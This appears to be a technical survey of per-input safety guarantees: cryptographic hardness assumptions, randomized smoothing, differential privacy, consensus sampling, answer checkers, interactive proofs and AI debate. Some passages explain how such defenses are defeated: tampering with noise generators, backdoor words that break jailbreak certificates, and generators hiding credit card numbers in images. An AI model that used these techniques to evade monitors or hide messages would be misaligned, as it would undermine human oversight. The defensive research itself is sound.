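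The RSA news in September was less surprising. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, reported that Eric Lu had factored an 862-bit number from a public list of challenges. Sixteen days later Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, announced the factors of an 896-bit one. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

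RSA relies on the assumption that the work needed to factor a number grows fast enough with its length to put the keys in use, of 2,048 bits or more, out of reach. Nobody had assumed that an 896-bit number was safe. The fastest published factoring method for ordinary computers is the number field sieve. By the usual formula for its running time, which is only a rough guide, 2,048 bits take about 35 billion times as much work as 896 bits, which would be about a trillion GPU-years at the speed of Weis's run. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also considers RSA-2048 out of reach for classical computers.

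### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 a much broader hardness assumption, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), turned out to be false. It concerns 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem with three variables per clause. Trying all 2^n settings of the n variables solves 3-SAT, and better methods lower the base from 2 to about 1.3. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH, which states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Researchers showed that if ETH held, the known algorithms for many other problems were close to the best possible.

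OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time, apart from a factor that grows only polynomially, is

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the algorithm works for any fixed number of variables per clause and can also count the solutions. Anthropic published its own proof soon afterwards. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof a month later.

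The fraction log log n / √(log n) approaches zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0. But the fraction shrinks slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is 0.97 for a million variables and reaches one half only at n = 2^256, or about 10^77 variables.

The actual algorithm is far worse than that. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the paper's own settings to calculate when the algorithm stops trying every possibility. The paper's main version simply tries every setting until a formula has at least 2^(10^10) variables. A second version, in the appendix, does the same for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Neither version is faster than exhaustive search on any formula that a computer could store.

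The refutation doesn't settle P versus NP, since the new algorithm is still much slower than polynomial. Fortnow notes that it also gives nothing new for problems such as the traveling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The results derived from ETH are now unproven, but many of them could still be true.

A different hardness claim was proved in November. In the 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent, the function that Lipton's corrector can repair, has no small *algebraic circuits*, which are computations built only from additions and multiplications. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes Anthropic's proof that an n × n permanent needs circuits of size at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))). This bound grows faster than any polynomial, but only slightly. Ignoring the hidden constant, it is about n^2.7 for n equal to a million, while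 the best known circuits have about 2^n operations. Cryptography can't use the theorem directly, because an attacker's program isn't limited to adding and multiplying.

### Quantum attacks on structured lattices

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some module-lattice problems, including some versions of structured LWE. For a module lattice made of k × k blocks of size n, the running time is about n^(poly(k)·log n), where poly(k) is a polynomial in k. For fixed k this is *quasi-polynomial*, slightly more than polynomial and far less than the exponential time experts had expected. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that these structured problems can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers.

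In practice, keys in use are as safe from this attack as they were before. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, examined the result. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest version of ML-KEM or ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer and are already far out of reach. The running-time formula alone would be very misleading, because both standards use blocks of size n = 256, for which n^(log n) is only 2^64. The factor that depends on k and the constants that the formula leaves out account for the rest. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also get stronger by increasing k, not n, whereas the speedup applies as n grows.

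The review group expects improvements to the attack but doesn't know whether they will ever threaten real keys. It also mentions that other researchers have used the refutation of ETH to build separate attacks for ordinary computers that are slightly faster than exponential. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic is somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run but still counts them among "the strongest public key algorithms available".

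Anthropic reported that it had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or classical, and three of its papers strengthened the theory behind them. The review group called this meaningful evidence for their security. Aaronson had long asked why standards bodies would "dance on the ledge" with structured lattices instead of accepting larger keys. Both here and in HAWK, the attack exploits the algebraic structure that keeps keys small.

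Two days later the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The reason became clearer on December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say that the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not name the affected systems or publish their methods, and they plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

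### What decades without a break are worth

When an assumption fails, it fails for all keys at once. The HAWK attack works on every HAWK key, so one attacker now has a mark in every column of the table of attackers and keys, and drawing a fresh key doesn't help.

A distributional guarantee rests on an assumption too, which is that future inputs will resemble the tested ones. OpenAI's forecast for "calculator hacking" was 21 times too low partly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. Nobody can write down the distribution of what people will type next month, so nobody can refute such an assumption in advance. A hardness assumption is a short mathematical statement, such as the claim that no efficient program can recover s from noisy equations with a given n and q. It is the same for every user, and anyone may try to disprove it. For HAWK-256, as Green notes, checking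 the attack only requires running the code and seeing whether it recovers a key. (The same assumptions can also work against safety, because a seller can use them to hide a backdoor in a trained model.)

The undisclosed weaknesses are an exception to this openness. Since December 5, the public has known that some widely used assumption is weaker than people thought, but not which one or by how much.

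A skeptic could object that a hardness assumption, like a language model that has passed its safety evaluation, has only passed every test so far. The usual reply is that years without a successful attack are better inductive evidence than a test score. Anthropic and OpenAI make this argument in their joint statement, writing that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. The people who attacked hardness assumptions were trying to cause a failure, and a success would have made them famous. They were also all working on the same problem. Factoring is the same task today as in 1977, so every failed attempt adds to the evidence. A language model gets new weights with each release, so failed attacks on the old weights are weak evidence about the new ones.

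This evidence can't justify a number like 2^−128, though. AES, the most widely used cipher, has been a standard since 2001, and nobody has published a practical attack on the full version. If every year were an equally good test, Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance of a break in the 26th year at 1/27, or about 4%. Nobody should take that figure literally, but no way of counting years gives anything close to 2^−128. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH and raised it to 96% after the theorem about the permanent, which still leaves a 4% doubt about something that all practical cryptography requires.

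The chance that a cipher fails is at most the chance that its assumption is false in a way that somebody can exploit, plus the chance that an attacker guesses the key anyway. The chance of guessing the key is small enough to ignore.

The age of an assumption is also a poor measure of how much work has gone into attacking it. Green thinks too few people have worked on the problems behind public-key cryptography, even old ones like RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. SIKE, another post-quantum candidate, rested on a problem that cryptographers had studied for about a decade before an attack broke it on a laptop in 2022. HAWK survived two years of expert review before an AI model broke it with 60 hours of work, while ETH stood for 27 years.

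But some assumptions have survived heavy use of AI, which is stronger evidence for them than another year without a successful attack. In the same project as the HAWK attack, Claude Mythos Preview produced about a billion tokens of work on AES. It improved an attack on a weakened version of the cipher, with 7 of the 10 rounds, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attacker would still need the encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages and about 2^89 further operations. Green calls this a modest improvement on a result from 2013. He expects ciphers like AES to hold up better than public-key schemes because their designers can make them as messy as they like, whereas a public-key scheme needs a neat mathematical structure that lets the owner of the secret key undo the encryption.

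Engineers can also avoid depending on a single assumption. The review group recommends *hybrids*, which combine schemes built on different mathematics. Two computers might agree on one secret with ML-KEM and another with an older method based on elliptic curves, then derive the encryption key from both, so that an attacker has to break both. If each assumption had a 4% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of losing both would be 0.16%. The failures of Knight and Leveson's programs were not independent. Two schemes based on structured lattices would make a poor pair, because one idea could break both. Elliptic curves and lattices have no known weakness in common, but a large quantum computer would break the elliptic curves, leaving only ML-KEM to protect the key.

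## Per-input guarantees from added randomness

Cryptographers design a cipher around its random key. Trained networks aren't designed that way, but a developer can add random choices around a network, or to its training, and prove something about the result without understanding the network. A self-corrector does this by replacing an input with random ones, each of which reveals nothing about the original on its own. Photographs and sentences can't be hidden this completely, but random changes can partly hide them. If those changes often turn two inputs into the same thing, a system that receives only the changed versions has to treat the two inputs almost alike.

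### Voting over noisy copies of a picture

*Randomized smoothing* makes any image classifier more stable. It copies a picture many times, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of every copy, runs the classifier on all the copies and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move a picture without changing the winning answer. They measure the distance between two pictures by squaring the change in each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), adding up the squares and taking the square root. Suppose the classifier labels a noisy copy of picture x "cat" with probability p, and p is above one half. Then "cat" is also the most likely label for noisy copies of every picture closer to x than

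R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above its average that a bell-curve variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. (With more than two categories, a separate limit on the runner-up's probability can give a larger radius.)

The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and the proof finds the worst classifier that labels 99% of this cloud "cat". Moving the picture also moves the cloud. The remaining 1% lowers the "cat" share most if it lies where the new cloud is much denser than the old one, at the far edge in the direction of the move. The worst classifier therefore separates "cat" from everything else with a flat cut through the space of pictures. After a move of distance d, it still labels a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) of the cloud "cat". In the example, that share is 91% for a move of 0.5 and falls to 50%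 at 1.16. Every other classifier with the same p keeps at least this share, so the theorem covers networks of any size and design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone can't justify a larger radius.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and calculated a lower limit for p that is wrong with probability at most 0.1%. This is a per-input guarantee, because the 0.1% is over the program's own noise and holds for any picture, whoever chose it. *LipNeXt* (2026) objects that even 0.1% is too high where security is critical, and that lowering it requires many more runs. But lowering it without adding runs reduces the radius only modestly. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the method can certify a radius of 3.8σ with an error probability of 0.1%, and 3.1σ with one of 2^−128.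 The runs are slow, taking 110 seconds for each large photograph in the 2019 experiments.

A program that needs only the answer, without a radius, can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds and abstained on 12% of the photographs because the vote was too close. An attacker can make the program abstain by altering a picture until the vote is nearly tied.

### How much smoothing certifies

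The usual test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Cohen and colleagues' classifier gave the right label with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49% of the photographs, and of at least 1.0 on 37%. These distances are small. A change of size 0.5 could alter one color value by half its range or, if spread evenly over the 150,528 color values of a 224 × 224 picture, alter each by about a third of a step on the 255-step brightness scale.

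Later methods first remove most of the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and then classify the cleaned picture. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier on pictures that the diffusion model had cleaned especially badly. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* reports 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1.0, compared with 68% and 59% for a leading method from 2022. The test used only 100 photographs, so the true value behind the 74% could be anywhere from about 65% to 82%.

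More noise allows larger radii but makes pictures harder to recognize. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured this tradeoff on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 noisy copies per picture.

| Noise level σ | Right without an attack | Right and certified at radius 0.5 | Right and certified at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% |
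| Chosen for each picture | 68.3% | 41.3% | 19.9% |

The first row contains a zero because, with 10,000 copies, no radius can exceed 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25. In the last row, a second smoothed classifier picks the noise level. Sun and colleagues proved that the certificate remains valid as long as the noise level is the same for all pictures within the radius, and that the error probabilities of the two classifiers add up. But a fixed σ of 0.5 did better in every column. Further training improved their method, but no one has yet found a single noise level that suits small and large radii equally well.

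A certified radius means the answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes how to make pictures that get a wrong label with a large certified radius. The attacker searches for a change that is larger than the original picture's certified radius but still hard to notice, and that makes the classifier give nearly all noisy copies of the changed picture the same wrong label.

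### Deleting words instead of adding noise

Numerical noise cannot be added directly to words. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls the choice of a suitable distribution of "noisy prompts" an open problem. Text methods with proven guarantees mostly hide or delete words at random.

Suppose a program picks 10 words at random from a 100-word email, has a spam filter classify only those words, repeats this many times and takes the majority vote. If an attacker replaces five words of the email, the chance that a sample contains none of them is C(95,10)/C(100,10), or 58%. The filter's answer on such a sample can't change, because its input is the same as before the attack. The attacker can therefore change at most 42% of the votes. If more than 92% of the votes were for "spam" before the attack, "spam" still wins.

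The filter has to recognize spam from ten words, and the guarantee quickly disappears if the program keeps more. If it keeps 70 of the 100, a single replaced word appears in 70% of the samples. A filter with a backdoor for that word would change its answer in all of them and flip the majority vote, so no certificate is possible without further knowledge of the filter.

This is a problem for *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which applies the method to harmful prompts for the language model Llama-3. The paper's preferred setting keeps 70% of the tokens, and it reports certificates against several changed tokens. But its theorem requires a smaller lead in the vote than its proof does, and the backdoor word is a counterexample to the theorem. The certificates reported for that setting are therefore invalid.

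*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes each word independently at random, with a higher probability in longer texts, which can spare more words. Its certificates cover inserted, deleted and replaced words. On four tasks, including spam detection and judging whether a film review is positive, the average certified radius was more than 50% larger than with earlier methods, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. The median number of altered texts that a certificate covers grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This corresponds to only about five more edited words, because in a text of a few hundred words each additional edit multiplies the number of possible versions by a million or more.

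Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edits is only a proxy for the change in meaning. Adding a single "not" can turn a positive review into a negative one, so a certificate that covers this edit guarantees a mistake. A jailbreak writer can also reword the whole prompt, which puts it far outside any certified radius. *CluCERT* (2025) restricts the random changes to ones that preserve meaning, to cover synonyms, but describes the use of smoothing on text as limited so far.

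### Tampering with the noise

The radius formula assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, attacked smoothing through this assumption. They altered the default random number generator of NumPy, a widely used library for numerical computing, and left the classifier and the pictures unchanged.

The library turns every 64 random bits from the generator into one noise value, and one of those bits determines its sign. In the strongest attack, the researchers always set this bit to "plus", so the noise only brightened pixels. The program then sampled only one part of the noise distribution around each picture and often found much more agreement there. On pictures from CIFAR-10, 28% of the certified radii grew by more than half, and one grew by a factor of 81. A milder version that changed only some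 of the signs still inflated one radius by a factor of 18. Dahiya and colleagues report that NIST's standard tests for random number generators, run with default settings, failed to detect the attack.

Overstating the certified radius matters because attacks start to work not far outside the true one. Dahiya and colleagues report that in Cohen and colleagues' experiments, an attacker succeeded 17% of the time at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% at twice the radius.

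Such an attack requires access to the victim's software or cloud service, but it has a precedent. In the 2000s the US National Security Agency got a random number generator with a hidden weakness into an official standard, and the security company RSA made it the default in one of its products. A cloud service could also attack smoothing without changing any generator. If a user adds the noise before uploading a picture, the service can remove that noise with a diffusion model and add its own.

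### Noise during training

The first certificates for smoothing came from *differential privacy*, which limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's record. When developers apply it to a language model, the published result is the trained model itself, and the coins are the random choices made during training. Let M be the training procedure. It is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if

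Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible results. (These ε and δ have nothing to do with the error rates earlier in the report.) This is a per-input guarantee in which the input is a pair of datasets. An adversary may choose every other record and know all of them.

A survey with an embarrassing yes-or-no question is a simple case. Each person secretly flips a coin. After heads they answer truthfully, and after tails they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is "yes" then reports "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" does so with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3 (about 1.1) and δ is 0. Each answer reveals little about the person who gave it, but the researcher can estimate the share of true "yes" answers by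 doubling the reported share and subtracting one half.

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, entirely with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Ignoring δ, any behavior of the finished model is at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely with a given sequence in the training data as without it. If someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the sequence was in the data, studying the model can raise that to at most 88%.

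In each of 100,000 training steps, the software takes a random batch of about 518,000 sequences and computes how each one would change the model's weights. It shortens any change that exceeds a fixed limit, adds the changes together, and adds bell-curve noise to the total. The standard deviation of the noise is 0.61 times the limit. That is too little noise to hide a sequence from an attacker who knew which batches contained it. But the dataset has about 13 billion sequences, so each one is in only about four of the 100,000 batches, and the attacker doesn't know which. Large batches help the model learn, because more sequences share the same amount of noise.

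This guarantee needs no hardness assumption, unlike a cipher's, provided the random numbers are truly random. It also covers anything anyone later does with the published weights, however much computing power they have. Google's researchers tested the model by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They found no case of memorization, whereas all the ordinary Gemma models had memorized some of their data.

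The guarantee protects only one sequence at a time, and a document could enter the training mixture up to seven times. For seven copies of the same sequence, the formula has to be applied seven times, which raises the factor from e² to e^14, or about 1.2 million. The guarantee therefore gives practically no protection to a secret that appears on many web pages. The δ is also large for so much data. A procedure that published each sequence with probability 1.1 × 10^−10 would satisfy the definition, and with 13 billion sequences it would publish one or two on average. The noise that Google used doesn't fail in this way, but the stated ε and δ don't rule out such a failure.

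Privacy also made the model much weaker. VaultGemma correctly answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. Its results resemble those of models from about five years earlier.

Privacy guarantees, like those from smoothing, require noise with the right distribution. Dahiya and colleagues recount Ilya Mironov's 2012 finding that textbook code for generating this noise produced the wrong distribution because computers round numbers, which broke the privacy guarantee without any tampering.

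### Accepting only what several models would write

Some harms can't be detected by inspecting the output. A picture can hide a secret message, and a long program can contain a deliberate weakness that no reviewer could find. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a defense that compares how likely several different models are to produce an output, without inspecting the output itself.

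The developer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. For each prompt, the program repeats these steps for up to R rounds:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and sample a response y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models would give exactly this response.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.

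If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, the program abstains.

For example, two of three models might be safe and give a certain harmful response with probability one in a billion, while the third gives it half of the time. The program draws this response in about one round in six. It accepts a drawn response with probability equal to the average of the two smallest model probabilities divided by the average of all three. Here that is one in a billion divided by about 1/6, or about six in a billion. For a harmless short answer to which the models give probabilities of 2%, 3% and 4%, the acceptance probability is 2.5/3, or 83%.

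The general bound follows in a few lines. The chance of drawing y in a round is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s smallest, which can't exceed the average over the s safe models. Summing over all responses in a harmful set U, and over R rounds, gives

Pr[the output is in U] ≤ R · (average probability of U under the s safest models).

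This bound holds for every prompt and every set U, so nobody has to define which responses are harmful. It helps only if the safe models' own risk is far below 1/R. In a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) said that current models may have a 5% chance of being jailbroken, and that a bound ten times as high is not very useful. Some jailbreaks also work on many models. The method is better suited to backdoors, because an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s of the models.

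### Overlap between the safe models

A program that always abstains would satisfy the bound, so the method is useful only if it usually answers. How often it answers depends on the *overlap* of the safe models, which is the sum, over all possible responses, of the smallest probability that any of them gives that response. The overlap is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never give the same response. Kalai and colleagues proved a limit on how often the program abstains, which holds if most of the models are safe, even if an adversary controls the rest. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, each round succeeds with probability at least 0.1, so the program abstains with probability at most 0.9^R after R rounds, or 35% after 10. Reducing this to 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the limit on the risk to 44 times the risk of the safe models.

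For long texts, the overlap can be tiny. Suppose two safe models write almost the same text but choose between two equally good words at several points. One model picks the first word 60% of the time, and the other picks it 40% of the time. With one such choice their overlap is 0.8, with 100 it is about 0.04, and with 1,000 it is about 2 in 10 billion. A program that combines them with an adversarial third model would then almost always abstain. The approach is more promising for short, constrained outputs such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

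In the main experiment, two sources used the open model Janus-Pro-7B to produce ordinary pictures. A third used the same model but hid a 20-digit credit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random returns a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no such pictures on 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. Both safe sources were the same model, so their overlap was perfect. This is the most favorable case, and separately trained models would be a much harder test.

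The risk bound applies to one prompt at a time. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a single output can leak at most log₂(R+1) bits of an adversary's message, or about 2.3 bits for four rounds. The card number takes 67 bits to encode, so after 29 pictures the bound no longer rules out a leak of the whole number. The program also needs the exact probability of a response under every model, which outsiders usually can't get from commercial services.

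*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never abstains and excludes models it identifies as unsafe. Its guarantee is still weak when overlap is low. Kalai and colleagues showed that a program that always answers can't guarantee a risk below 1/Z times that of the safe models, where Z is the chance that a round of the original method succeeds. If Z is one in a billion, that factor is a billion. The variant can do better only if it excludes the right models.

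### Useless systems with perfect guarantees

All of these proofs treat the model as a black box and compare two situations, such as a picture and a nearby one. They would work equally well for a very bad model.

| Method | Source of the coins | Holds for every | What it limits | A bad system that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Noise added to the input | Picture within the radius | Changes in the answer | A classifier that labels everything "cat" |
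| Differential privacy | Noise and random batches in training | Pair of datasets that differ in one record | Dependence on that record | Training that ignores its data |
| Consensus sampling | Choice of model, sampling and acceptance | Prompt and set of harmful responses | Risk relative to the safest models | Three copies of one harmful model |

The classifier in the first row has an infinite radius, the training in the second has an ε of 0, and the three copies in the last row never abstain because they agree on every response. These guarantees don't show whether a real system is any good, so developers test it on samples. The 74% for ImageNet, for instance, combines a per-input guarantee of stability with a distributional estimate of how often the stable answer is right. Someone with a new photograph can compute its certified radius but can't tell from it whether the label is correct.

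## Checking each answer instead of the model

For some kinds of question, a program can check whether an answer is right, which a certified radius can't show. If the program rarely accepts a wrong answer, it gives a per-input guarantee no matter what produced the answer, even a neural network that nobody understands.

Let G be the system that produces answers and V the checker. V is *sound* with error δ if

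for every input x and every wrong answer y, Pr over V's coins [V accepts y as the answer to x] ≤ δ.

V is *complete* if it always, or nearly always, accepts right answers. A *wrapper* runs G on x, passes the answer to V, and returns it only if V accepts. For every input, the wrapper returns a wrong answer with probability at most δ, because G's answer is either right or one that V accepts with probability at most δ. This bound requires only that V flip its coins after G has answered. It doesn't depend on how accurate G is, what data it was trained on or who designed it. If the wrapper lets G try again after a rejection, up to R attempts in total, the bound becomes Rδ.

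### A matrix multiplier that nobody has to trust

Suppose a network multiplies 10,000 × 10,000 matrices of whole numbers. Like the blind-spot model, it is right on 99% of random pairs and always wrong on the rest. Freivalds' check tests the network's answer C for the product AB by comparing Cr with A(Br), where r is a random vector of 0s and 1s. Each round misses a wrong product at most half of the time, so after 128 rounds with independent random vectors, the chance of missing it is at most 2^−128. The 128 rounds take about 38 billion multiplications, or 4% of the trillion that the schoolbook method needs.

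The wrapper still returns nothing for 1% of the pairs. For matrices, this is easy to fix by using the schoolbook method whenever the check fails.

| System | Wrong answers on random pairs | Wrong answers on the worst pair | Work besides the network, as a share of the schoolbook method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1% | 100% | None |
| Network and check | At most 2^−128 | At most 2^−128 | About 4% |
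| Network, check and schoolbook method | At most 2^−128 | At most 2^−128 | About 5% on average, just over 100% on the worst pair |

An attacker who knows the network's blind spots can make the last system slow but can't make it wrong.

The checker also needs fresh randomness during training. If a developer trains the network on the checker's verdicts and always uses the same random vector, training will reward any error that cancels out for that vector.

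### Proofs that a computer checks line by line

Some checkers, such as Lean's, use no randomness. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program called its *kernel* checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. If the kernel has no bugs, δ is zero.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second without sleeping would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the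 Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The checks did not depend on how much of the argument came from Alpöge and how much from Claude, or on how often either had been wrong along the way.

People still have to check a few things around the proof. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, accepts a Lean proof only if the kernel accepts it and it depends on nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms and any assumptions its author has declared. The second condition is necessary because Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof. A generator could use it in place of every proof, and the file would still compile. Somebody also has to read the theorem's statement to make sure it is the Riemann hypothesis, but that means reading a few lines instead of 17 million.

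Someone can convince others that a proof exists without showing it to them. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the Riemann hypothesis as an example. A person with a proof can answer random challenges about an encrypted version of it until experts are statistically certain that the proof exists. The experts learn nothing about the proof except a limit on its length.

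An *interactive proof* is a conversation between a powerful prover who may lie and a weaker verifier who flips coins. Suppose the prover claims that two diagrams of dots and lines are different, meaning that no relabeling of the dots turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one diagram by flipping a coin, relabels its dots at random, and asks the prover which one it was. If the diagrams are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the relabeled diagram gives no information about the coin flip, so the prover guesses right half of the time. A lying prover therefore has about a one in a million chance of passing twenty rounds. Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can settle any question that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if finding the answer takes exponentially long.

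### Models that prove their own answers

In an ordinary interactive proof, the honest prover succeeds on every input, which nobody can expect of a trained network. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, therefore require the model only to convince the verifier often. The verifier is an ordinary program, written by people who have proved it sound for every input and every prover. The model's *verifiability* is the probability that the verifier accepts when x comes from a distribution μ and the model supplies both the answer and the proof. The title of the NeurIPS version, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025), describes this split. A model with verifiability β is also right on at least a share β − δ of inputs from μ, but the user of a particular answer doesn't need that average, because the verifier has checked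 that answer.

Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such a model. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates records of conversations in which the verifier accepted. They prove that this works under simplifying assumptions that neural networks don't satisfy. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model produces its own answers and proofs, the training program runs the verifier, and accepted attempts become more likely. This method needs no example proofs, but the model must already succeed sometimes. A variant of it has since become a common way to train large language models.

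Their experiments used a small transformer that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The proof is a pair of integers. To show that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, for example, the model can supply 4 and −5. The verifier checks that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 must divide the left side, and therefore 18, so none can be larger than 18. No proof can make the verifier accept a wrong answer, so δ is zero.

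| Training | Right answer | Right answer with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | No proofs |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model in the last row gave a wrong answer on 1.4% of the 1,000 test pairs and a right answer with a faulty proof on another 2.6%. Its user would see a refusal in both cases. Training with verifier feedback took four million steps, compared with 100,000 for training on transcripts with intermediate steps. Nobody needs a network to find common divisors, so the experiment is a test of the training methods. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) uses language-model agents as provers for harder claims from six families. Each family's verifier accepts a false claim with probability below 2^−23, or about one in eight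 million. Running the conversation six times and requiring the verifier to accept each time would lower this probability below 2^−128.

A verifier can also check the training instead of the answers. In Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, someone without the resources to train a model uses relatively few random examples to check that an untrusted trainer's model has an average error close to the best possible. This takes less work than training but gives only a distributional guarantee.

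### Debate before a human judge

Many questions have no formal check. Whether a contract protects a client, for example, depends on human judgment, and paying an expert to read every clause of every draft would cost too much. The theorems about interactive proofs don't help, because they rely on translating the whole computation into algebra, and nobody has a formula for human judgment. For such questions, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a human decides which is right.

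Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, found a form of debate in which the honest debater is guaranteed to win on every question, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. One debater, Alice, writes out all the reasoning behind her answer. The other, Bob, names one step that he says is wrong. The human judges only that step, so the amount of human judgment doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning. If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her steps is wrong, and an honest Bob can name the first wrong one. If all her steps are right, the human rejects Bob's accusation.

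*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge has to read when a computation involves no human judgment. For a computation with a million elementary steps, 23 bits are enough. Twenty identify the step that Bob disputes, and the other three are Alice's claims about that step's inputs and output.

Human judges also disagree. The 2023 paper's protocol for this case has Alice state how likely a person is to accept each step, and if Bob objects, human raters decide whether her estimate was close enough. Suppose a review of research on caffeine and learning leaves out a study, and Alice says that three in four people would find this a serious flaw. If Bob disputes her estimate, the raters look only at that study. The correct side wins each debate with probability at least 3/5, so by the usual bound for majority votes, taking the majority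 result of about 4,400 debates reduces the probability of error to 2^−128.

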